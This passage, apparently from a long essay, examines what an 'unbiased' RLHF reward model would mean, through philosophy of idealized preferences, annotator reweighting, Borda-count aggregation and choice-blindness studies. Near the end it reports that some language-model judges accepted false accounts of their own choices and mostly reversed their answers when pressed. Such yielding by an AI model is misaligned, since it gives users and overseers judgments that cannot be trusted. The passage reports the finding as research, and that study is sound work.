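In this theory, the ideal belief is whichever one produces the labels that lead to the best trained policy, even if that belief is false. In the paper's simulation, agents learned to cross a grid with cliffs, and a fixed share of their moves was random. When half of the moves were random, labels based on the correct share led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels based on the false belief that no moves were random. When a tenth were random, the same false belief led to a better return than the correct one, 3.11 compared with 1.47.

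For the human study, the team recruited 259 people online. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After attention checks, the team analyzed only the answers that 46 people per group gave with extreme confidence.

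People who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than people who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we draw one person from each group, the one who saw the crash is more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the other is.

So beliefs about what the car would do off camera can shift labels in a predictable direction. The study doesn't show how far ordinary labels are from well-informed ones, because the group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. It also can't show which group was mistaken, since that depends on how well the car drives. The size of the effect is uncertain because the team dropped more than 40% of its participants, along with every less confident answer. People who rate a language model's answers probably hold comparable beliefs, such as whether a user will check a claim before acting on it,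 but a study of driving clips can't measure how much those beliefs affect their ratings.

### Could anyone compare all the options?

An idealized preference is a usable target only if the idealized person is a coherent idea. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. For example, a fully informed person would have to experience many possible first kisses to know what each would be like, but after one they can no longer experience another as someone who has never been kissed.

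The obvious repair is to have the idealized person live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. According to crazy88 and the co-author, Sobel replied that remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and that the process might drive the person insane. He also objected that a person's idealized self would give different advice at different times, with no obvious way to choose between the versions.

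They propose replacing the one person who has lived every life with a parliament of many versions of the person, each developed along a different path, who vote and trade with one another. This removes the need for amnesia and gives a rule for combining conflicting advice. They concede that no member could compare all the lives, so the parliament might still misjudge some of them. Gwern thinks such errors are tolerable, because Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs and no moral theory can offer one.

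Connie Rosati raised two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The first is that a person's good must connect with what they care about, but full information could turn them into someone who cares about other things. If someone hates chocolate, they don't gain a reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them would want it. Rosati also doubts that the informed advisor is possible. The advisor would have to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness from the inside, and anyone changeable enough to do that would have no stable personality with which to prefer either.

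Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the related complaint that the account identifies people with their current motives and ignores their ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu counts those ideals among the person's motives. Norlin's own reply, which is more useful here, is that Rosati's arguments work against accounts in which the person knows everything about their options, but not against those in which the person knows only as much as they are capable of knowing.

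Most comparisons of answers need even less than that. To decide whether A or B better answers a question about history, an annotator needs a few facts and doesn't have to live through anything. Rosati's worry about changed tastes still applies. An annotator who learned everything about the history of medicine might come to love the subject and prefer 2,000-word answers to every question about it, but that preference wouldn't show what users should get. This is a reason to give the annotator facts about the two answers and change nothing else about them. Facts aren't enough for some prompts, such as when people ask chatbots whether to have children. Sobel's objection applies in full there, because the better answer may depend on what two very different lives would be like.

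### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch asked in a 2005 paper what justifies moving from actual to idealized preferences. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) sets out his argument and replies to it. Enoch compares idealization to maintaining a watch. We charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a well-kept watch tracks it better. If the time were whatever the watch showed, no reading could be wrong, and we wouldn't have this reason to charge the battery.

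Giving annotators a fact-check raises the same dilemma. If an answer is better because it is accurate, the fact-check helps annotators recognize the better answer. But then the reference point is accuracy, and a developer who can check the facts directly hardly needs the annotators. If an answer is better only because people prefer it, it's unclear why their preferences after the fact-check should count for more than their preferences before it.

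Sobel replies that the independent fact the idealization tracks is a fact about the option. A person who wants something under a false description doesn't, in a sense, want the thing as it is. Similarly, someone who tests which ice cream people like best has them cleanse their palates between samples so that they respond to the ice cream and not to a lingering taste, such as toothpaste. The tester isn't steering them toward a correct flavor, and can even run the test without knowing which flavor is which.

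This seems right for the running example. An annotator who picked B because they believed its claim meant to choose an answer that was both agreeable and true. After the fact-check, they know the claim is false, and they can still prefer B. But the reply supports less than Harsanyi or Yudkowsky asked for. It justifies correcting false beliefs about the answers, but doesn't obviously justify making annotators calmer, kinder or more like the people they wish they were, since those changes alter the person who judges and may not change what they believe about the answers.

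Another response is to stop claiming that idealized preferences make an answer good. Yudkowsky's proposal, as crazy88 and the co-author read it, is meant to find out what people value rather than define it, so it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. The drawback for a reward model is that if the idealized preference is only evidence of the true value, a developer who wants to call the model unbiased still has to say what the true value is.

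### More time, a fact-check and expert advice

"Better informed" can describe more than one condition. Suppose the developer tries three ways to improve the pool's judgments. The results are again invented.

| Condition | Share preferring B | Gap, B minus A | Error of the fitted +0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more minutes to think | 55% | +0.20 | too high by 0.20 |
| A fact-check of both answers | 25% | −1.10 | too high by 1.50 |
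| A conversation with an expert | 10% | −2.20 | too high by 2.60 |

All three count as improvements, but even the sign of the result differs among them. A policy trained on labels from people with more time would still move toward agreeing with the user's mistake.

If people simply adopted the expert's choice, the labels in the expert's row measure the expert's preference, and experts may care more about precision than users do. That row therefore isn't necessarily the most idealized or the best. Yudkowsky's proposal lets the annotators decide how to idealize their own preferences, but someone still has to choose which annotators decide, and those who have already talked to the expert may recommend talking to experts.

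Even a single condition can be ambiguous. Sobel lists David Velleman's 1988 paper on Brandt among several works expressing doubt that any procedure could show a person accurately what all their options would be like. Part of the difficulty is that facts have to reach people in some form. People might learn from one accurate fact-check that B repeats a false claim, from another that B gets one date wrong, and from a third how someone came to harm by believing the claim. These could move B's share by different amounts, so "the share among people who know the facts" has no definite value until someone specifies the wording.

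Sobel's answer suggests choosing the presentation that gives the most accurate impression of the option. That rules out a frightening story about a trivial error. More than one presentation will probably qualify, so a developer should try several fair wordings and see how much the results vary. If B's share runs from 20% to 30%, the reward gap runs from −1.39 to −0.85. The size of the gap is uncertain, but A gets the higher reward under every wording. If B's share were below 50% under some wordings and above 50% under others, the developer could not say which answer informed people prefer.

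### A floor of accuracy, and a goal nobody shares

Kazeev and Phan would replace extrapolation with fixed requirements. They want developers to train AI for competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to check each of these against something other than approval. Developers would check accuracy with forecasting scores and calibration tests, and honesty by testing whether the confidence a model expresses matches its internal probabilities. Within these limits, Kazeev and Phan would let AI systems adapt to people's different values.

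They object that coherent extrapolated volition defines the right outcome by what people would want, so nobody can apply it without working out the whole extrapolation. Accuracy can be required without that work, because the phrase "if we knew more" already presupposes it. They also think it is dangerous to let the idealized public decide whether an AI should be honest. Overstating how well a treatment works can help patients stick to it, and idealized people might approve of such lies. Under the floor, their approval would not be enough to let an AI tell them.

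In the running example, the floor gives A the higher reward without a survey. It doesn't determine how much higher, or how to rank two accurate answers that differ in tone or emphasis. Judging competence also requires further choices. As Kazeev and Phan acknowledge, one can judge educational advice by later earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and picking among these is a value judgment. They also defend the floor as what people want from AI when they reflect on it. This defense appeals to idealized preferences, although it idealizes them much less than Yudkowsky does, and it leaves the floor open to Enoch's question about why reflection should be decisive.

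*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) lets users decide what kind of assistant they want. Some may want one that simply follows instructions, and others one that holds them to their long-term goals. The paper distinguishes guidance that a user has authorized from goals that someone else imposes. This consent answers the charge of paternalism, but it means the reference point for bias differs between users, even for the same pair of answers.

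Another criticism is that better-informed people may still disagree. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, describe coherent extrapolated volition as the purest case of a search for one goal that humanity already shares without knowing it. In their view, this treats moral disagreement as the product of misunderstanding or too little thought. They argue that no argument will remove some disagreements about basic values, and that people live together anyway because norms, courts and legislatures help them manage conflict. Trying to find a common goal may end with one group imposing its values on the rest.

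This criticism is somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky, who writes that the AI should leave options open where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, and that the attempt should fail visibly and safely if those wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. The criticism is stronger against the measurement-error model. After the fact-check, 25% of people still prefer B, and the model treats each of those votes as noise around an idealized share. Some may be noise, but others may come from people who understand both answers and think kindness matters more than correcting a small mistake. More information won't change their minds, so it is wrong to call their choice an error.

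### Where the idealized preference can be observed

Idealized preferences are easiest to defend as a standard when a developer can create the ideal condition. A developer can measure what annotators choose after reading a fact-check of both answers, but nobody can test what they would choose if they knew everything. The developer can collect two labels for each pair in a sample of comparisons, one with the fact-check and one without, and measure a reward model's error against the informed labels with the same formula that works for uninformed ones.

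This works best on questions with checkable answers, such as the user's factual mistake, a calculation or a piece of code, because the relevant information is short and few people dispute it. The annotators can say afterwards whether they stand by the change, so the extrapolation stays within the short distance that Yudkowsky thought safe between friends. The developer should also accept the choices of annotators who read the fact-check and still prefer B, because discarding them would make the study measure accuracy instead of informed preferences.

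The method helps little when someone asks for a poem, a letter of condolence or advice about leaving a marriage. A fact-check can catch a false statement in the advice, but the annotator's choice between two honest answers may depend on how long they think, whom they consult and what they have lived through. Each of these gives its own reward gap, so calling a reward model unbiased on such prompts has no definite meaning until the developer says which gap it should match.

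## Unbiased with respect to a population

The people who label answers are rarely the people who will use the finished system. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, while a popular chatbot has millions of users. If the system should reflect its users' preferences, the contractors' preferences matter only as evidence of those. A reward model that matches the contractors perfectly is still biased with respect to the users if they would have preferred different answers.

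*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) treats this as a question of governance. Annotator pools are typically convenience samples that over-represent some groups. The makeup of the pool helps determine whose values a model learns, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

A survey of users can measure this target without a theory of what better-informed people would want. But the developer has to choose whether to count today's users, everyone the system is meant to serve, or everyone its answers affect. This choice can reverse a reward gap. In the running example, 70% of new users and 20% of experienced users prefer answer B, which agrees with the user's mistake. If the user base is split evenly between the two groups, 45% of users prefer B. If new users grew to more than 60% of the base, a majority would prefer B and the true gap would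 change sign.

### The wrong people and the wrong rule

People who call a reward model "unrepresentative" may mean either of two errors. Sampling error here means that the annotators differ from the population, so an answer's share of their votes differs from its share in the population. (Statisticians also use the term for random variation, which shrinks with more labels, but this error doesn't.) Aggregation error means that training combines people's votes into a ranking using a rule the developer wouldn't defend. A perfectly representative sample removes the sampling error but doesn't change the aggregation error.

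### Reweighting the annotators

Survey researchers correct an unbalanced sample by dividing the population into groups and giving each person in group $s$ the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s},$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the population and $S_s$ its share of the sample. For a reward model, the developer multiplies each comparison's term in the logistic loss by the annotator's weight.

New users make up 80% of the annotator pool but 50% of the user base, so their weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Experienced users get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. B's weighted share of the labels is

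$$0.8 \times 0.625 \times 0.70 \;+\; 0.2 \times 2.5 \times 0.20 \;=\; 0.35 + 0.10 \;=\; 0.45,$$

and the fitted gap moves from +0.41 to −0.20, the true value for the user base.

Reweighting works only if the annotators in each group vote like the rest of that group. Suppose only 50% of ordinary new users prefer B, but new users in the pool prefer it more often because they are paid by the label and don't check facts. The true share is then 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%, but reweighting still gives 45%. The developer also needs to know each group's share of the pool and of the population, and to have annotators from every group. If experienced users were 1% of the pool, each of their labels would count 99 times as much as a new user's, and a handful of people would determine half the result.

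Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested the correction in a simulation with classifiers of offensive tweets. They imagined a population with equal numbers of two types of people, one more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive, and a pool of labelers with twice as many lenient people as strict ones. Instead of weighting the loss, they duplicated the strict type's labels, which has much the same effect. The model's predicted probabilities became about as accurate as with a representative pool. Without the correction, their error grew as the difference between the two types' chances of calling a tweet offensive increased.

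However, the correction made little difference to a measure of yes-or-no accuracy. So a developer who checks only how often a reward model picks the preferred answer could miss an error in the size of the gaps. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, duplication helped only on tweets that had divided the original annotators. Because each simulated person's type fully determined how likely they were to object to a given tweet, the simulation couldn't test whether real annotators resemble the rest of their group.

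An experiment by Sana and colleagues casts more doubt on that assumption. They used PRISM, a public dataset that records the demographics of the people who rated its conversations. They chose 145 of the 1,394 raters by a lottery like those used for citizens' assemblies, so that the panel matched US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. They then trained a language model directly on the panel's preferences. GPT-5.2 compared this model's answers with those of a model trained on all the raters, using 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on. The panel's model won 61.8% of the time.

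Only 56 of the 145 panelists came from the US part of the study, so people in Britain and elsewhere stood in for Americans with similar demographics. The team also tried keeping all the raters and weighting each by their chance of selection. Averaged over many lotteries, this gives the same training objective as drawing a panel, but the weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. Since the team trained on a single panel, some of the panel-trained model's advantage may come from the particular people drawn. Sana and colleagues concede that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

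### Whose opinions reward models reflect

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the opinions of 60 demographic groups in US surveys by the Pew Research Center. The models scored every possible answer to each of 493 survey questions. Elle converted the scores to percentages by extending the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options, then measured how far they were from the percentage of each group that chose each answer. The resulting alignment score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the greatest possible distance.

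The level of alignment depended mostly on the model. In a parallel test on PRISM, alignment with all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the groups that matched best were largely the same across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 across survey groups. It was 0.91 for groups defined by income and 0.83 for political party, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and matched groups with more extreme political views less well. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group had little effect on alignment and often reduced it.

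These numbers partly reflect how far apart a model's scores are. A model that gives every option nearly the same score will be close to any group whose members are evenly divided. This could partly explain why different models are close to the same groups. Elle also collected most of the data in 2024. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 27 reward models and preference-trained language models for social bias, and found that better results on standard benchmarks don't guarantee less bias.

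Reweighting the annotators wouldn't necessarily remove such patterns, because the base model also affects the rewards. Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models and found that those built on Llama ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

### Why Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count

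Suppose the sample is perfect, so the labels give the exact share of the population that prefers each answer to each other answer. Training still has to turn these shares into one score per answer. The best-fitting scores rank the answers by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation in the proof back to Zermelo, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

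Fix a prompt and a finite set of answers. Draw the two answers in each comparison independently from a distribution $D$ that gives every answer some probability. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of the population that prefers $y$ to $z$, with $P(y \succ y) = \tfrac12$. The Borda count of $y$ is its average share against a randomly drawn answer:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

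With unlimited labels, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big].$$

Assume that each answer can take any score and that the loss has its minimum at finite scores $r^*$. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every score is zero. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, so collecting the terms that contain $r(y)$ gives

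$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\big] = 0.$$

Because $D(y)$ is positive, it follows that

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(y) - r^*(z)\big)\big].$$

The right side is the same increasing function of $r^*(y)$ for every answer, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

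The fit adjusts the scores until each answer's average predicted share equals its average actual share. The proof does not require people to choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, but it does require every answer to have its own free score. A neural network instead computes all scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and co-authors for rewards that must be a weighted sum of fixed features. In some cases, the fitted reward ranks one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second.

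### Hidden context and strong minorities

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. In the paper's main illustration, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. One question is whether the chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students.

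Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and find the grant information a small nuisance, worth −1 compared with other content, while it is worth +20 to low-income students. The average utility of mentioning the grant is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2. But 80% of the labels are for the response without it, so the fitted reward gap is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

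The customers may also not be representative of the students the company wants to serve. If 40% of those students have low incomes, reweighting raises the gap to −0.41 and the average utility to +7.4, but the chatbot still leaves the grant out. Reweighting has removed the sampling error, so the remaining error is aggregation error, at least for a developer who thinks average utility is the right standard. The labels would be the same whether the information were worth +0.1 or +200 to low-income students.

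With two answers, the Borda count is just a majority vote. For any number of answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues show how it differs from average utility. Write $u_i(y)$ for the utility of answer $y$ to person $i$, and $F_i(u)$ for the share of answers that this person values less than $u$, counting ties as half. Then

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[F_i(u_i(y))\big], \qquad \text{while average utility is } \mathbb{E}_i\big[u_i(y)\big].$$

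Because $F_i$ is always between 0 and 1, each person's influence is capped, however much is at stake for them. A low-income student who ranks the grant information first adds the same amount whether that information is slightly useful or determines if they can afford college. The cap can also be a safeguard, because maximizing average utility can mean catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences. The two rules agree if people's disagreements amount to independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer.

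Borda count can override majorities too. In another example from the paper, answer X has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Answer Y has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and answer Z has a value of 2 for everyone.

| Answer | Average utility | Borda count | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6.0 | 0.57 | 2 of 2 |
| Y | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1 of 2 |
| Z | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 of 2 |

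X beats each of the others 60 to 40, but Y gets the highest reward because it beats Z 90 to 10. The order also depends on which answers the developer includes. If the language model that writes the candidates produces three nearly identical versions of Y, X leads Y by 0.58 to 0.56, though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted loss that reduces this effect by counting near-copies less, but the developer must then decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

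Overriding a majority is not obviously a defect. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank red above green above blue, and the other three rank blue above red above green. Red gets seven pairwise wins and blue gets six, so Borda picks red even though a majority ranks blue first. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but red is everyone's first or second choice, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broad acceptability over depth of support, and mention the classic complaint that it gives bland answers an advantage.

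People can also gain by lying, which is a more practical worry. If the three who like blue best claimed to prefer green to red, blue would win with a score of six, against five for green and four for red. Annotators who understood the training procedure could do the same.

### Taking a majority vote before training

Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. X would then come first in the table, and blue would beat red. A 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one, and strength of preference still has no effect, so the grant information still loses.

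The change is complete only when each pair has enough labels for the vote to always match the population's majority. With three labels per pair, an answer that 60% of people prefer wins the vote about 65% of the time, and Y still comes first in the table. With five labels, it wins about 68% of the time, and X comes first. The labeling budget can therefore change which answer gets the highest reward.

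### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal is distributional preference learning, which estimates a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and models choices as

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The spread is meant to capture disagreement, so unlike uncertainty from a lack of data, it needn't shrink as labels accumulate.

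To test the method, they used a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model isn't given the standard, which makes it hidden context. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard, because otherwise the prompts would have revealed the standard. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick chatbots into misbehaving. The "cautious" versions score each answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the mean.

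| Method | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring. Learning a spread did not reduce the problem by itself, since both versions did worse than the standard model when the team scored answers by their means. Cautious scoring is another rule for combining judgments, and it gives something close to a veto to whoever likes an answer least.

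The spread also helped detect conflicting labels. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the team trained on helpfulness labels alone, 77% on harmlessness labels alone, and 53% on the combined data. The drop revealed the conflict without anyone telling the model about it. However, the relabeling made the conflict sharper than in the original data, and two sets of instructions are much simpler than the disagreements of a whole population. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) therefore tests later models of this kind on both picking the answer that annotators prefer and identifying the pairs they disagree on.

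A rule that cautiously picks the option with the best worst result wouldn't necessarily help the low-income students. If we measure utility relative to what students have without the grant information, the worst result of mentioning it is −1 and the worst result of omitting it is 0, so the rule omits it. If we instead count missing out on the grant as a loss of 20, the worst result of omitting it is −20, so the rule mentions it, even though the labels are the same.

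Comparisons also don't determine the size of the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Its method fixes the scale with two extra labels per answer, which record whether the answer's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. For example, if an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. The method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets where annotators disagreed. But other reward models and language models acting as judges supplied the extra labels, so the scale for measuring people's disagreement came from models rather than from those people.

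### The voting rule already in the loss

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions. A developer who fits the usual loss to individual labels is using Borda count to rank whatever answers the language model happened to write, probably without thinking of this as a choice. Majority voting before training, cautious scoring and training for the worst-off group would each be a different rule. A developer who calls a reward model unbiased with respect to its users therefore has to name the rule as well as the population.

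In the running example, 55% of users prefer A and 45% prefer B, so Borda and Copeland both rank A first. If the users who prefer B care about it much more than the others care about the correction, average utility would rank B first, but no number of comparisons between A and B would reveal that difference in intensity.

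## The view that the standard must be chosen, because no settled preference lies behind the labels

Many psychologists doubt that people have a settled preference before they are asked for one. If people partly make up their minds in response to how someone asks, a pair of answers may have no true reward gap until somebody decides what should count as the better answer. A developer who matches the annotators, corrects them for ignorance or combines the views of a whole population assumes that each label reports an existing preference, even if the report is mistaken or unrepresentative.

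A philosophical argument also leads to this conclusion. Even when annotators have firm preferences, those preferences don't settle what a reward model should estimate. The developer still has to decide whether the annotators are there to apply the company's policy, supply information or make the decision themselves.

### Annotators who defended the answer they had rejected

In an experiment published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for it in the kind of labeling used to train reward models.

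Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic preference dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why. In four of the 20 trials, this was the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

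These people may still have had a preference. The page showed only one answer, so they had to remember their choice to notice the swap. In 69 of the swaps, the written reason matched the answer the person had really chosen, even though they raised no objection. In 42 it matched the substitute, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. Ordinary annotation software also records the label when the annotator clicks, before any swap could happen. Testing whether the labels themselves are stable would require showing people the same pair again, which Wu leaves for future work. Earlier studies that Wu cites give better evidence that choosing shapes preferences. In those studies, swapped choices of faces carried over into later choices, and reversed political answers shifted people's voting intentions.

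In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on the Anthropic data after flipping some of the labels at random. Because Wu introduced the flips, the results show how much unstable labels would matter, not how common they are. Like careless choices, random flips pull every reward gap toward zero but can't reverse one as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. Large gaps shrink the most. If 99% of annotators prefer one answer, flipping 10% of the labels lowers that answer's share of the labels to 89.2% and cuts the reward gap from 4.60 to 2.11.

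A developer who checks only which answer scores higher will therefore miss most of the damage. In the smaller of Wu's two models, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped. But the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. In the larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.

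Random flips are a mild kind of error. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the signal nearly vanished in both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest differences left most of it intact. Wu suspects that real instability is concentrated in pairs with small score differences. The evidence comes from language models acting as judges, which were more likely to accept a false account of their own choice when their preference had been weak.

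Those judges are not an obvious replacement for people. Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had picked the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, but the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu described their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the median model changed its answer 91% of the time. Most of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

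### The same annotator on two occasions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for instability in two existing datasets: PRISM, from which Sana and colleagues drew their citizens' panel, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673 were. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included, since a check on nearly 44,000 pairs at the same similarity threshold gave 55%.

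One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting on three occasions and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, though the requests differed only in technical wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort such responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion and replies because the task requires it, as with the greeting. A constructed preference is one assembled on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, when a chatbot replied neutrally to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model, one annotator rated the reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Measurement artifacts come from confusion about the task, and the remaining responses reflect genuine preferences.

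How much this matters for bias depends on whether the swings mostly go in one direction. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that the team judged equivalent. In two pairs, the average rating was almost the same under both wordings (6.2 and 6.2, then 48.2 and 49.3). Some individuals' ratings changed a lot, but those changes cancelled out, so they were only noise. In the third, the reactor pair, the average was 79.6 under one wording and 64.7 under the other. More labels would make both averages more precise but wouldn't show which one reflects the real harmfulness.

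Both datasets also consist of ratings, while most reward models learn from comparisons. A person who scores everything 20 points higher on a good day is inconsistent by this measure but might choose the same answer from each pair on any day.

For their main result, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed a ratio for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$:

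$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of equally many of } a\text{'s ratings drawn at random}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings of unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The team simulated small labeling jobs by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful (rated above 50). Drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

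That is a large effect, but "removing inconsistent annotators" here means removing half the pool. Removing a random half would probably reverse some close verdicts too, and the simulation didn't test this. The ratio also can't distinguish an erratic annotator from a discerning one. Someone who rates a worried question about self-injury at 10 and a request for instructions at 90 will have a high ratio because they see a real difference. Some of the link between inconsistency and leniency may come from people who don't treat every prompt on an alarming theme as harmful. If so, a developer who drops them to clean the data has quietly adopted a stricter definition of harm.

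### Whether a rational chooser lies underneath

Economists have argued about a similar problem for two decades. Welfare economics traditionally judges policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. Sugden (2023) asks how this standard can be justified if preferences vary with things that have nothing to do with people's interests. Behavioral economists usually treat the variation as a mistake and reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly.

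Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Suppose a diner takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. The diner knows all about both foods, so there are no false beliefs to correct, unlike in the case of the annotators who hadn't seen a fact-check. To say that the diner really prefers fruit, we have to assume an inner agent who ranks the two regardless of position, and nothing in the diner's behavior shows that such an agent exists.

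The same could happen with answers A and B, where B agrees with the user's factual mistake. Imagine that 60% of annotators choose B when asked which answer is more helpful, but only 30% do when asked which they would rather rely on. The reward gap (B minus A) is +0.41 under the first wording and −0.85 under the second. A purifier would treat both gaps as distorted readings of a single number. On the view that people construct their preferences, there is no such number, and each gap is correct for the question asked.

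Defenders of behavioral welfare economics have several replies. The philosopher Daniel Hausman published a comment on the critique, and Infante and colleagues answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that his response still relied on an inner rational agent. *The econ within or the econ above* tries to do without one. It bases purification on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how well the person reasons. If a diner wants above all to eat healthily but takes cake only because it was in front, the diner's attitudes clash, and we can see this without assuming an inner rational agent. This seems right when the person has a further commitment to appeal to, but a diner who has none could settle on cake or fruit with equal coherence.

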